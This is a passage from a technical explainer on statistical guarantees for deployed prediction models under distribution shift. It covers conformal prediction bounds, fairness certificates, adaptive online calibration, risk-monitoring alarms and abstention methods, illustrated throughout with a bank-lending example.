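Total variation can be large even when coverage has barely changed. Suppose conformal scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a software update rounds them to three decimal places. The old scores almost never had exactly three decimals, so the total variation distance between the old and new scores is 100%, its maximum. But no score moves by more than 0.0005, so coverage at any threshold changes by at most 0.05 percentage points.

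The Wasserstein distance, which comes from the theory of optimal transport, is the average distance we would have to move the old scores to obtain the new ones. In this example, it is about 0.00025. Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein-Regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift*, use the bound

coverage gap ≤ √(2L·W),

where W is the Wasserstein distance between the two score distributions and L is the highest density of the calibration scores. Here L is 1, so the gap is at most 2.2 percentage points. That is much better than a limit of 100%, but still far above the true change, since the bound has to allow for all the movement to happen near the threshold.

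If the bank can limit how far every score moves, rather than only the average movement, the bound becomes L times that limit, which is exactly 0.05 points in the example. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) derive such a bound for images in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*. They assume that each class stays as common as before, that its images change by a limited amount and that the model's scores vary smoothly with the image.

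The same paper also studies calibration on the model's own predictions, for users who have no new labels. The proven coverage then falls by at least the model's error rate, plus a term for the size of the shift. In a test on small photographs with added noise and an 80% target, coverage was 49% with this method and 52% with the old calibration data. A version that replaced the model's least certain predictions with random labels reached 91%, but its sets contained 3.8 answers on average, compared with 2.3 for calibration on true labels. On the noisiest handwritten digits, the same version reached only 53%, so it doesn't guarantee the target.

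*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* gives an upper bound on the coverage gap using only unlabelled data from Q. The bound allows for each new case to have whichever answer gives the highest or lowest score, so it is consistent with the example of the two worlds with identical applications, but it can be very loose. The main version bounds only the average gap over all coverage targets from 0% to 100%, so the gap at 90% could be larger.

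### An experiment with several sources

A bank with several branches can also limit the shift by assuming that its future applicants will be an unknown mixture of those at its existing branches. A limit on the error that holds at every branch also holds for any mixture, so the bank can calibrate on each branch separately and use the highest threshold. But one difficult branch may then make the prediction sets large at every branch.

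Xu and colleagues compared this worst-case method with one that tries to make the sources more alike. Their method trains the model with a penalty on the Wasserstein distance that remains between score distributions after weighting the inputs, then applies weighted conformal prediction. They used six datasets, covering aircraft wing noise, traffic speeds and the spread of epidemics, with three or ten sources in each.

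Across coverage targets from 10% to 90%, the new method reduced the average coverage gap to 3.2 percentage points, with prediction sets 37% smaller on average than those of the worst-case method. However, the worst-case method's guarantee holds for every mixture, while the new method only narrows the gap. Ordinary and weighted conformal prediction gave even smaller sets, but their coverage was further from the target. On one traffic dataset, weighting without the penalty made coverage worse.

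The experiments support the choice of the Wasserstein distance. On five of the six datasets, it ranked shifts by their effect on coverage more accurately than total variation did.

### Group disparity under a limited shift

The simplest margin also applies to gaps in approval rates between groups. If the distribution within each group shifts by at most ε in total variation, each group's approval rate changes by at most ε, and the gap grows by at most 2ε. Limiting only the shift of the whole population gives a much weaker guarantee. If that limit is 2% and a group makes up 10% of applicants, the entire shift could occur within that group and change its approval rate by 20 percentage points.

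*Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* assumes covariate shift within each group and limits the standard deviation s of each group's density ratio. Its theorem bounds the increase in the gap between the groups' approval rates by the sum over the groups of s√(b(1 − b)), where b is the group's old approval rate. For a given s, this bound is largest when the old rates are 50%. In the earlier example, the model approved 87% of one group and 81% of the other. If s is 0.2 for both groups, the gap could rise from 6 points to almost 21.

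The paper also tests its bounds on 1.6 million US census records. For changes within states between 2014 and 2018, which mostly affected how many people had high incomes, the label shift bound was above the real change but of the same order of magnitude. For differences between states, the covariate shift bound was useful only at some of the model's cut-offs.

*Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2022) bounds the model's average loss on every population that lies within a given distance of P and in which all groups have the same rate of each outcome. The method divides the population by group and outcome. If only the proportions of these parts change, an efficient calculation finds the exact worst case, but the bound is looser if the people within each part may change too. When compared with the losses on 30,000 randomly generated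 populations for each dataset, the bounds were usually tight if only the proportions changed.

This certificate is hard for the bank to use because it requires equal outcome rates. Suppose the bank's two groups are the same size, and 95% of one and 85% of the other repay. Kang and colleagues measure the shift by the Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 to 1, and the nearest population with equal repayment rates is about 0.06 away. If the limit is smaller than that, no population within it has equal repayment rates, so the certificate covers nothing. If it is larger, the certificate describes how the model would perform if the groups repaid equally often, which may not be true of the bank's next applicants.

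Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, bound the approval gap itself, or the gaps in equalized odds, when people's features may move by a limited Wasserstein distance. They assume that the numbers in each combination of group and outcome stay the same, which rules out a recession. When no applicant's features move by more than δ, the gap grows by at most

(share of applicants within δ of the cut-off) / (share of the smaller group).

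If 2% of applicants are that close to the cut-off and the smaller group makes up 10% of applicants, the margin is 20 points, because all the borderline applicants could belong to that group. Ehyaei and colleagues also prove that the worst case computed from a large enough sample is, with high probability, at least as large as the true gap. The theorem does not specify the constants that determine how large the sample must be. When they trained 10,000 models on samples of 1,000 home-equity loan applications, the computed worst case was typically above the gap in the full dataset.

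In *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026) assume that only the proportions of the groups change. Each group's approval rate then stays the same, and so does the gap between them, but the overall approval rate can change. For example, if a model approves 80% of one group and 40% of the other, its overall rate falls from 80% to 40% as the second group's share grows from 0% to 100%.

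Taturyan and colleagues' method combines models trained on different group proportions so that the overall rate stays near a chosen target. The guarantee holds with high probability for every proportion in a range at once, but it is weakest at the ends. For a range from 10% to 90%, the deviation allowed at the ends is about 2.7 times that allowed in the middle. They trained a model on Californian data and tested it on 11 other states with different racial compositions. Its approval rate stayed closer to the target than those of the other methods, but it still varied because the states differ in more than their group proportions.

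### How large a shift should the bank allow for?

All these guarantees depend on a limit on the size of the shift that the bank has to supply, and past data can't prove that the next shift will stay below it. One can fairly object that the bank has only replaced an unproven assumption about the kind of shift with one about its size. Cauchois and colleagues call the choice of distance and limit "a longstanding problem" and describe their own way of estimating a plausible shift as "still heuristic".

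The objection is weaker when something physical limits the shift. Siahkali and colleagues have sensors in mind, and an engineer may know how much noise or blur to expect from a sensor. The objection still applies to lending, because no physical law limits how many borrowers default.

The bank could look at how much its miss rate changed in previous years. If the next yearly shift is exchangeable with the last ten, it has at most a one-in-eleven chance of being larger than all of them. To reduce that chance to 5%, the bank would need 19 years of records, and the economy may have changed over that time. The records also give only a lower limit on the distance. If the miss rate rose from 2% to 6%, the total variation distance was at least 4% and the largest density ratio at least 3, but either could have been much larger.

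Past shifts can rule out margins that are too small. Cauchois and colleagues cite researchers who built new test sets for two image collections, following the original procedures closely. Published models made 50% to 100% more errors on the new images. Where errors doubled, the largest density ratio must have been at least 2, so a margin based on Γ = 1.5 might have failed even though nobody intended a shift.

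Another option is to report how large a shift the system can withstand, instead of assuming its size. Suppose the bank has proved an error rate of at most 2% on the old distribution and has a limit of 5%. It will stay within that limit under any shift with a total variation distance of up to 3%, and under any shift that makes no kind of case more than 2.5 times as common. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* recommends something similar for fairness guarantees. Its conclusion compares them to measurements, which are of limited use without a stated uncertainty. A bank with a proven approval gap of 6 percentage points and a limit of 10 could report that it tolerates a shift of up to 2% within each group.

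This seems the better way to present the guarantee, because the figures depend only on the calibration data. Someone must still judge whether the limit on the shift is large enough, but a regulator who remembers that defaults tripled in the last recession can see at once that a factor of 2.5 may not be enough.

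## Can a system restore its guarantee by correcting itself as outcomes arrive?

A bank that learns outcomes quickly can count its own errors and become more cautious when there are too many, without guessing how large the next shift in the data will be. This correction limits the average error rate over time, whatever happens to the data. No informative method can limit the chance of an error on each individual day under unknown shifts.

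### Adjusting the level after every outcome

Suppose again that the bank predicts each day's total loss from defaults as a range and learns the actual figure that evening. It wants the range to miss on 10% of days. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, let the level at which the bank calibrates its range change from day to day. If αₜ is the working level on day t, the next day's level is

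αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − eₜ),

where α is the target, γ is a step size, and eₜ is 1 if the range missed and 0 otherwise. With α at 10% and γ at 0.01, a miss lowers the level by 0.009, which widens the next range, and a hit raises it by 0.001. Nine hits cancel one miss, so the level stays roughly constant only if the range misses about one day in ten.

To prove the guarantee, we first show that the level can't go far. At a level of zero or below, the range contains every possible loss, so it can't miss and the level has to rise. The level therefore never falls below −γ. Above 1 the range is empty and always misses, so the level never exceeds 1 + γ. Adding up the updates over T days gives

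αT − (number of misses) = (final level − α₁) / γ.

The right side stays bounded however long the bank continues. Dividing by T gives

|share of days missed − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT).

With a starting level of 0.1 and γ at 0.01, the share of misses is within 0.091 of the target after 1,000 days and within 0.0091 after 10,000. Most of this margin is for ranges that miss too rarely. For ranges that miss too often, Fang gives the tighter limit (α + γ)/(γT), which is 0.011 after 1,000 days. Counting from the first day, the bank never has more than 11 misses beyond the one in ten it allows.

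The proof assumes nothing about the data, so the bound would hold with certainty even if someone who knew the method chose each day's loss to defeat it. But the bound applies only to the average miss rate since the start, so misses can cluster. If the level were 0.1, the range could miss twelve days in a row before the level fell below zero.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the daily volatility of 12 stocks and found that it performed well on all of them. They show four in detail, chosen because a fixed level clearly failed on them. One was the mortgage company Fannie Mae, whose volatility the fixed level failed to cover during the 2008 financial crisis. For these four, the adaptive method's coverage over windows of 500 trading days varied no more than it would if misses were independent and occurred at a 10% rate.

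### Useless rules that meet the same guarantee

A rule that ignores the data can do just as well by this standard if it gives a range containing every possible loss on nine days out of ten and an empty range on the tenth. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) describes a rule of this kind, and *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) uses one as a baseline in its experiments. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) argues more generally that a correct long-run frequency ensures neither reliable coverage at any one time nor informative sets.

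The adaptive method can also behave a little like this. With a step size γ of 0.2, a single miss at a level of 0.1 lowers the level to −0.08, and the next five ranges contain every possible loss. Smaller steps make such episodes rarer. But in *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* (2024), Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that a version that adjusts the conformal threshold directly, by a fixed step, swings between almost no coverage and full coverage infinitely often, even on independent data from one unchanging distribution. This happens because a long enough run of unlucky outcomes pushes the threshold to its maximum, and such runs keep recurring.

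### Smaller steps as time passes

One response is to shrink the steps over time. If conformal scores lie between 0 and 1 and the step on day t is ηₜ, the share of misses after T days is within (1 + η₁)/(η_T·T) of its target. With steps of t^(−0.6), coverage settles at its target if the data are stable and the model also settles down. But the guarantee is weaker, allowing a gap of 12.6 percentage points after 1,000 days and 5.0 after 10,000, compared with 2.1 and 0.2 for a fixed step of 0.05. The bank also reacts more slowly to late shifts. By day 10,000 each miss raises the threshold by less than 0.004, so raising it by 0.5 would take at least 140 misses.

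Some conflict between the two aims is unavoidable. A perfectly calibrated range, which misses with probability exactly 10% every day, averages 1,000 misses in 10,000 days, with a standard deviation of 30, so it often exceeds 1,000 by more than 11. The adaptive method with γ at 0.01 never exceeds 1,000 by more than 11, so after a chance run of misses it has to widen ranges that were already calibrated.

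Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) find in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* that a method can keep the long-run gap within a multiple of 1/√T on every data sequence and still match the rate at which split conformal prediction approaches correct daily coverage on stable data. Any limit that shrinks faster makes daily coverage less accurate. Their method uses split conformal prediction and overrides it only when it would otherwise break the long-run limit. Shrinking steps are less efficient because, for a limit of order 1/√T, the daily coverage errors add up to order T^(3/4) instead of √T.

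### Recent windows and groups

A bank may care more about the past year than about the average since it began. Fang shows that in any later window the adaptive method can exceed its allowance by about 1/γ misses, or 101 with γ at 0.01. In a year of 250 working days, the bound permits 126 misses instead of 25. The worst case follows a long calm period, in which even narrow ranges rarely miss and the level climbs towards 1. When a crisis comes, it takes over 100 misses to bring the level back down.

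Later methods run several copies with different step sizes and combine them. Yang, Kim and Park (2026) report in *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* that Gibbs and Candès used this approach to obtain a guarantee over all windows of a chosen length, under mild smoothness assumptions. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* extends the idea to windows of every length at once.

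That paper also measures regret, which is a method's penalty minus that of the best fixed threshold chosen in hindsight. The penalty is α for each unit by which a range is too wide and 1 − α for each unit by which it is too narrow. If the right width is always half the maximum, the best fixed threshold incurs no penalty, while the useless rule's penalty averages 9% of the maximum width per day. Regret therefore detects the useless rule, although *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* notes that low regret often has no direct connection to the coverage users want.

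An average over time can also hide a high miss rate on certain kinds of days, such as those near the end of a month, just as an average over applicants can hide a high miss rate in one group. The bank could keep a separate working level for each kind of day, each with its own limit of 11 excess misses. That limit still allows a miss rate of 21% on a kind of day that has occurred only 100 times.

Multivalid prediction allows the groups to overlap. As *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) defines it, coverage within each group must also be close to the target among days with the same threshold value. The useless rule fails this test because its coverage is 100% on the days with a full range and zero on the others. *Parameter-Free and Group Conditional Online Conformal Prediction* (2026) introduces a method that has guarantees for each group and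 doesn't require the user to choose a step size.

### Limiting the true miss rate

The guarantees so far cover only the misses that happened, so a bank with unreliable ranges may meet them by luck. Fang's method instead limits the true miss rate, which is the probability that a day's range will miss, given everything the bank knew when it issued the range. With probability at least 1 − δ, the running average of these probabilities since the start is at or below α at every moment.

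Nobody observes the true miss rates, but the difference between their sum and the number of misses has an expected change of zero each day given the past, even if the distribution shifts daily. An anytime-valid bound can therefore limit this difference at all times simultaneously. Fang adds the resulting margin to the count of misses and uses the total in the update. The method also keeps a buffer large enough to absorb a day when a miss is certain. When the working level is zero or below, the method abstains by giving a range that contains every possible loss.

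This makes the method slow to start. If a shift on the first day made a miss certain, the running average would be 100% that day. Fang shows that before day 1/α, which is day 20 for a 5% limit, a method with this guarantee can give a bounded range with probability at most δ. With α and δ both at 5%, the version of Fang's method with the narrowest ranges abstains for the first 309 days.

Fang ran 500 simulations of 10,000 periods each, with shifts after periods 4,000 and 7,000 and a limit of 5%. The table shows the highest true average that each method reached in the median simulation.

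| Method | Highest running average | Highest average over the last 500 periods | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal prediction | 7.9% | 27.9% | never |
| Adaptive conformal inference | 5.9% | 7.5% | up to 2% |
| Fang, running average | 3.9% | – | 16% before the first shift, then 3% |
| Fang, last 500 periods | – | 0.1% | 96% |

The last row shows how a guarantee over short windows becomes uninformative. The margin must cover chance variation at both ends of the window, and it grows at least as fast as the square root of the time since monitoring began, but the limit for a window of 500 periods stays at 25 misses. Once the margin exceeds 25, the method can guarantee that limit only by giving at most 25 bounded ranges per window, so it abstains at least 95% of the time.

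Windows that grow faster than the square root of time avoid this. When the window covered the latest half of the history, the method abstained in 46% of periods before the first shift but only 7% after the second. The worst average for ordinary adaptive conformal inference was only 7.5%, so it seems more useful than the version with the guarantee if the bank cares about the last 500 days.

### Running cost and other losses

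The summing argument works for any bounded loss, as long as some setting is cautious enough to keep the loss at or below its limit. Unlike conformal risk control, it doesn't require the loss to fall steadily as caution increases.

For example, the bank can apply it to running cost, which it knows immediately. Suppose the bank adjusts the width w of the middle range after each application by subtracting 0.001 × (cost − $5). A referral costs $30.10 and narrows the range by 0.0251, while any other application costs $0.10 and widens it by 0.0049. Only a referral narrows the range, and the bank refers nobody when w is zero or below, so w can't fall below −0.0251. If w starts at 0.2, the total overspend is at most (0.2 + 0.0251)/0.001, or about $225, however many applications arrive. After 10,000 applications, the average cost is at most about $5.02.

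The bank can't control both error and cost by adjusting only the width of the middle range. In a recession, correcting for errors would widen the range while correcting for cost would narrow it, so the bank would have to choose which limit to guarantee.

### Group disparity across batches

Applications often arrive in small batches, and a limit on the gap between groups within each batch can be too strict. In a batch of one man and one woman, both would have to receive almost the same score. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (Troxell, Roemer and Montúfar, 2026) instead lets single batches exceed the limit and corrects for it later.

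Troxell and colleagues' method changes the model's scores as little as it can while penalizing the gap between the groups' average scores. The penalty rises after a batch whose gap exceeds the limit ε and falls after one whose gap is below ε. They prove that the average gap, weighted by batch size, is at most ε in the long run. The guarantee is asymptotic, so it doesn't limit the gap after any particular number of batches.

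The average gap within batches can also differ greatly from the gap among all applicants. Suppose one batch has 90 men and 10 women, who all score 0.8, and another has 10 men and 90 women, who all score 0.2. Neither batch has a gap, but men average 0.74 overall and women 0.26. Troxell and colleagues note that the two measures agree when each group's share of the batch stays stable.

Equal average scores don't ensure equal approval rates either. Suppose everyone in one group has an estimated default risk of 20%, while half of the other group has an estimate of 0% and half has 40%. Both groups average 20%, but a bank that approves applicants with estimates below 30% would approve all of the first group and half of the second. But a limit on the gap in average scores, like one on the gap in approval rates, doesn't require outcome data.

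### Outcomes that arrive late

The bank learns each day's total loss that evening, but it may wait years to learn whether a new borrower repays. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) shows that a delay of τ steps splits the adaptive method into τ separate copies, each used every τ steps. With a delay of five days, days 1, 6 and 11 share one working level, and days 2, 7 and 12 share another. Each copy can have its own excess misses, so the bound on them is τ times as large.

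Suppose the bank makes one prediction per working day and waits three years, or 750 working days, for each outcome. With γ at 0.01, each of the 750 copies can have up to 11 excess misses, or 8,250 in total. After 40 years and 10,000 predictions, the bank would have proved only that it missed at most 92.5% of the time. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) has a similar result for outcomes that arrive up to D rounds late, in which D multiplies the terms that depend on the step size.

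Actual performance depends on how long conditions last. El Halabi and Brandt compare the delay with the time it takes for the correlation between prediction errors to decay to about 37%. If that decay time is two years and the delay is three years, about 22% of the correlation remains when an outcome arrives. In simulations, the ratio of delay to decay time explained performance well when the errors themselves were persistent, but less well when only their volatility persisted or when the data switched between regimes. *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (2026) notes that delay can also cause the system to overcorrect, because it issues several predictions before the effect of its last adjustment can be measured.

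### Outcomes the bank never sees

If a lender updates its model only on loans it has granted, the guarantee covers only those loans, since the outcomes of declined applications stay unknown. Suppose the model approves 700 of 1,000 applications, declines 150 and refers 150. If 35 of the approved applicants default, the error rate among approved applicants is 5%. But the model may have made anywhere from 35 to 185 errors, depending on how many of the 150 declined applicants would have repaid. The lender could even reduce its measured error rate by declining more people, while the number of declined applicants who would have repaid increased.

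Missing outcomes are less harmful when the system's errors can still be detected. Yang, Kim and Park study systems that see the correct answer only when the prediction set contains it, so a missing answer means the set was wrong. They prove a long-run guarantee that holds even if an adversary chooses each case in response to earlier predictions. A bank that declines an application cannot detect its errors this way, because it never sees whether the applicant would have repaid.

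*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that comes closer to the lender's problem. In each round, the system either issues a prediction set and receives no feedback, or requests the correct answer and issues no set. Over T rounds, it makes these requests at random, each round with probability T^(−1/3), which is 1 in 100 when T is a million. Because the choice is random, the answers give an unbiased estimate of how each candidate threshold would have performed over all the rounds.

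Skalse and colleagues prove that expected coverage over T rounds falls short of a chosen level by at most order T^(−1/3), even though the system never checks a set it has issued. With 100 candidate thresholds, their theorem implies a shortfall of at most about 5.3 percentage points over a million rounds, so the bank could guarantee expected coverage of 90% by aiming for about 95.3%. Over 1,000 rounds the bound is about 53 points, which is too large to be useful.

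For the bank, asking for an answer would mean granting a loan regardless of the applicant's score. A million applications would require about 10,000 of these trial loans. If the model would have declined 20% of these applicants and half of those default, the trial loans would add about 1,000 defaults. Choosing the trial loans more cleverly might help in practice, but Skalse and colleagues prove that it can't improve the worst-case guarantee. They assume that the sequence of cases is fixed in advance, which would no longer hold if people applied because they had heard about the trial loans.

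## Can a system detect that its guarantee has failed, or decline to answer?

A bank that receives some new outcomes can use them to run an alarm. It then recalibrates or retrains the model only when the outcomes prove that the error rate has risen too far, rather than adjusting its thresholds after every outcome. The bank can also let the model decline the cases it is likely to get wrong.

### Why a daily test raises false alarms

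Suppose the bank tests every evening whether its error rate has risen, using only that day's outcomes, and raises an alarm if the p-value is below 5%. Even if nothing has changed, it will raise a false alarm about once every 20 days on average. Testing all the outcomes so far makes false alarms rarer, but one is still certain if the bank continues for long enough. This is because the usual margin shrinks in proportion to 1/√t after t outcomes, and the average will eventually fall outside any margin of that kind by chance.

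*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2022) shows the problem with repeatedly checking a standard limit, using simulated runs of up to 1,000 outcomes each. At any one sample size, a standard 90% lower limit was too high in about 10% of runs, as intended. But the share of runs in which it had been too high at least once soon rose well above 10%.

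The bank could divide δ among the tests. If it tests after every 25 outcomes and halves the share of δ each time, the margin in this simulation never falls below about 11 percentage points. Shares that fall more slowly let the margin shrink further, but they still waste data, because a test on 1,025 outcomes nearly repeats the test on the first 1,000.

A confidence sequence avoids this waste. It gives a limit after each outcome, and with probability at least 1 − δ, all the limits are correct. The betting method of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas can provide one because it bounds the chance that the gambler *ever* multiplies the stake by 1/δ.

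### An alarm for harmful shifts

Podkopaev and Ramdas compute an upper limit U on the error rate under P once, from the calibration data. After each new outcome, they compute a lower limit Lₜ on the average error rate since deployment. The alarm sounds when

Lₜ > U + ε,

where ε is the increase that the bank is willing to tolerate. If both limits are correct, the true average since deployment is at least Lₜ, which is more than ε above the old error rate, so the alarm is justified. A false alarm therefore requires one of the limits to be wrong. If U fails with probability at most 2.5% and the sequence Lₜ does too, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

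The proof requires a bounded loss and independent cases, but it allows the distribution to drift in any way and outcomes to arrive late or in batches. The betting limit assumes a constant error rate, so for drifting data Podkopaev and Ramdas use a different confidence sequence, which tracks the average of a changing rate.

Older monitors raise an alarm for any departure from independent draws, even if the error rate is unchanged. In simulations, one such method responded similarly to a harmful drift and a harmless one. It also missed a harmful shift that was present from the first case, because the new cases were all consistent with one another.

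Podkopaev and Ramdas tested their alarm on a small network trained on clean handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. Only one of three distortions, moving the digits within the image, consistently set it off, although a person would arguably find that one the mildest. In a test of prediction sets for photographs, only the heaviest of three levels of fog consistently reduced coverage by more than the tolerated 5 percentage points.

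### How many labels does the alarm need?

The theorem limits false alarms but doesn't guarantee that the alarm will sound promptly, or at all, so a monitor that never sounds would satisfy it.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, derive an approximate formula for the delay. If the new error rate is p and exceeds the alarm threshold by Δ, the number of labels is about

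ln(1/δ) / (λΔ − ψ(λ)·p(1 − p)), with ψ(λ) = −ln(1 − λ) − λ.

Here δ is the failure probability of the lower limit and λ is a setting between 0 and 1. The table applies the formula to a rise in error from 5% to 10% that is present from the first label. It assumes the best λ and a total false alarm probability of 5%. If the model made 50 errors on 1,000 calibration files, U is about 6.5%.

| Alarm threshold | Labels needed |
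|---|---|
| A fixed limit of 5% | about 290 |
| U, with no tolerance | about 690 |
| U plus 1 percentage point | about 1,300 |
| U plus 2 percentage points | about 3,400 |

With a tolerance of 5 points, the threshold would be 11.5% and the bank should never expect an alarm. The figures are somewhat optimistic, because the best λ depends on the new error rate, which the bank doesn't know in advance.

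A late shift takes longer to detect, because good early results hold down the average error rate. If the error rate rises only after 1,000 labels at 5%, detection takes about 1,600 labels instead of the 690 in the table. To avoid this delay, the bank could start a new test at every label and act on the first test that raises an alarm. But the guarantee would then be that a false alarm takes at least 1/δ labels on average, which is only 20 labels for δ = 5%. To raise that average to 10,000, the bank must set δ to 0.01%, and detection with a fixed limit then takes about 900 labels instead of 290.

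*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) compares betting-based monitors with a simple check of the running error rate. In one set of tests, the simple check detected a violation after 166 steps on average but gave false alarms in about 4% of cases. A betting monitor took 262 steps and gave no false alarms.

For a lender that waits three years for outcomes, the delay may matter more than the number of labels, because even 290 labels describe decisions it made three years ago.

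### Monitoring without labels

No method can detect every harmful shift without new outcomes, because outcomes can change while the inputs stay the same. A monitor without access to outcomes therefore needs an assumption about how errors show up in the inputs.

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, train a second model to predict the first model's errors. They use labelled data to choose a cut-off above which the second model flags a case as a likely error. In deployment, they track the share of cases flagged. Suppose the second model flags 10% of the bank's old files, and false flags, where the first model was right, make up 2% of all old files. If it later flags 16% of applications, and false flags still make up no more than 2% of all applications, then the first model is wrong on at least 14% of applications.

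That proviso is the method's assumption that the average share of false flags since deployment never exceeds the share on the calibration data. The assumption can fail if a new group of applicants looks risky but repays reliably. Even when it holds, the monitor can miss a shift that causes errors on cases the second model rates as easy. Amoukou and colleagues don't claim that the assumption always holds exactly, but they found only small violations in realistic tests.

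The second model only has to rank cases roughly by their risk of error, so it needn't be accurate. In tests on four tabular datasets, it explained less than 30% of the variation in errors, but the monitor detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Directly averaging the predicted errors detected 67% of the shifts, with 41% false alarms.

Natural shifts were harder to detect. Amoukou and colleagues trained income classifiers on 2014 census data from single US states and applied them to other states and years. The monitor detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and about 2% of its alarms were false. The average of predicted errors detected only 1% of the harmful shifts. All these results come from a more sensitive version of the test, whose guarantee covers only errors that the second model flags. Those errors could increase while the others decrease.

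Monitoring is harder if the model changes during use. In test-time adaptation, a model updates itself on unlabelled inputs as they arrive, so a cut-off chosen before deployment may stop separating its errors from its correct answers. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, use a signal such as the model's uncertainty and recalculate the cut-off as the model changes. Their assumption is slightly weaker than that of Amoukou and colleagues, because false flags may increase as long as unflagged errors make up for the excess. In the example, false flags could rise from 2% to 5% of applications and the true error rate would still be at least 14%, provided the monitor also missed errors on at least 3%. But without outcomes, the bank can't check this assumption either.

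### Combining a few labels with many guesses

Zhang and colleagues avoid such assumptions by requiring at least one true label in every round. A second model predicts the outcomes of the unlabelled cases, and their method uses the labelled cases to correct its bias. Suppose the predicted outcomes give an error rate of 7% on the unlabelled applications and 6% on the labelled ones, but the true outcomes of the labelled ones give 10%. The corrected estimate is 7% + (10% − 6%), or 11%.

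This estimate is right on average however bad the second model's guesses are, so the limit on false alarms holds without any assumption about that model. Good guesses make the estimate less variable, so the alarm can sound sooner.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method with one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases per round, allowing a 25% chance of a false alarm. In the first test, they gradually added noise to photographs, and the true average error passed the limit at round 600. Their alarm sounded at about round 760, compared with 800 for the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas. The method of Schirmer and colleagues, which used no labels, raised no alarm. In the second test, a small language model began receiving harder questions, and its average error passed the limit at round 280. The alarm sounded at about round 500, compared with 530 when using labels alone. With guesses from GPT-4.1, a stronger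 model, it sounded at about round 450.

The method reduces the number of labels needed only modestly, partly because combining guesses with labels widens the range of values the estimate can take, and the lower limit has to allow for this. By Zhang and colleagues' formula, even a second model that always guessed correctly would only cut the 290 labels in the earlier example to about 190. The method also doesn't shorten the wait for the remaining labels.

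### Declining the cases a model may get wrong

*Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) defines two kinds of risk for a model that may abstain. The marginal deployment risk is the average loss over all cases, counting each declined case as zero loss. The selective deployment risk is the average loss over only the cases the model decides. Bai and Jin recommend controlling the marginal risk when there is a fixed limit on total harm, and the selective risk when the model should decide only low-risk cases.

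The bank's 5% limit on errors among all applications is a limit on marginal risk, for which Bai and Jin's method makes the same decisions as conformal risk control. Selective risk, the error rate among applications that are not referred, is harder to limit because referring more applications can raise it. Bai and Jin limit it using an e-value, a number E ≥ 0 computed for each new case such that the average of L × E is at most 1, where L is the unknown loss. A large E is therefore evidence that L is small.

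To construct E, they rank cases by predicted risk and choose a cut-off. A new case above the cut-off gets E = 0. A case below it gets

E = (n + 1) / (total loss of the calibration cases below the cut-off + L).

Multiplying E by L gives n + 1 times the new case's share of the total loss. That share averages at most 1/(n + 1) because the cases are exchangeable, so L × E averages at most 1. Since L is unknown, the method uses the value of L that makes E smallest.

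For a batch of m cases, the method finds the largest k for which at least k cases have E ≥ m/(αk), and lets the model decide those cases. Each adds L/k to the average loss per decision, and L/k is at most αLE/m. Summing over the batch shows that the expected average loss per decision is at most α.

Suppose the bank has 1,000 files, a batch of 100 applications and a 5% limit. If 60 applications are below the cut-off and the files below it contain 29 errors, each of the 60 has an E of 1,001/30, or 33.4. The required value is 100/(0.05 × 60), or 33.3, so the model decides all 60. With 30 errors, the model would need a stricter cut-off.

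This guarantee holds on average across batches, and a batch in which the model decides nothing counts as zero error. A model that decided applications in only one batch out of 20, and got all of them wrong, would have a selective risk of 5%.

Bai and Jin applied the method to choosing drug candidates, predicting how long patients stay in intensive care and releasing machine-written X-ray reports. The average risk stayed close to or below its target in all three. In simulations, methods based on Hoeffding's inequality also met the targets but decided far fewer cases.

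The guarantee extends to covariate shift. It holds exactly if the bank knows the density ratio, and asymptotically if the bank has to estimate the ratio. Like other guarantees under covariate shift, it doesn't cover a recession, because a recession can change how features relate to outcomes.

### PQ learning: abstaining on unfamiliar inputs

A system can also decide what to decline by comparing its training data with unlabelled deployment data. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) call this PQ learning in *Beyond Perturbations*, where P is the training distribution and Q is the deployment distribution. The learner receives labelled examples from P and unlabelled ones from Q, and returns a model and a region of inputs on which the model answers. They prove that, for any P and any Q, the model will with high probability give few wrong answers under Q and decline few cases under P.

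The main assumption is that one fixed rule gives the correct answer for every input under both P and Q, and that this rule belongs to a known, limited class. The size of the class is measured by its VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. For linear scoring rules with nine features, d is 10.

The Rejectron algorithm first trains a model that fits all the training labels. It then searches the class for another rule that agrees with the model on the training data but disagrees with it on many deployment cases. The system declines every input on which the two disagree, and the search continues until no such rule remains.

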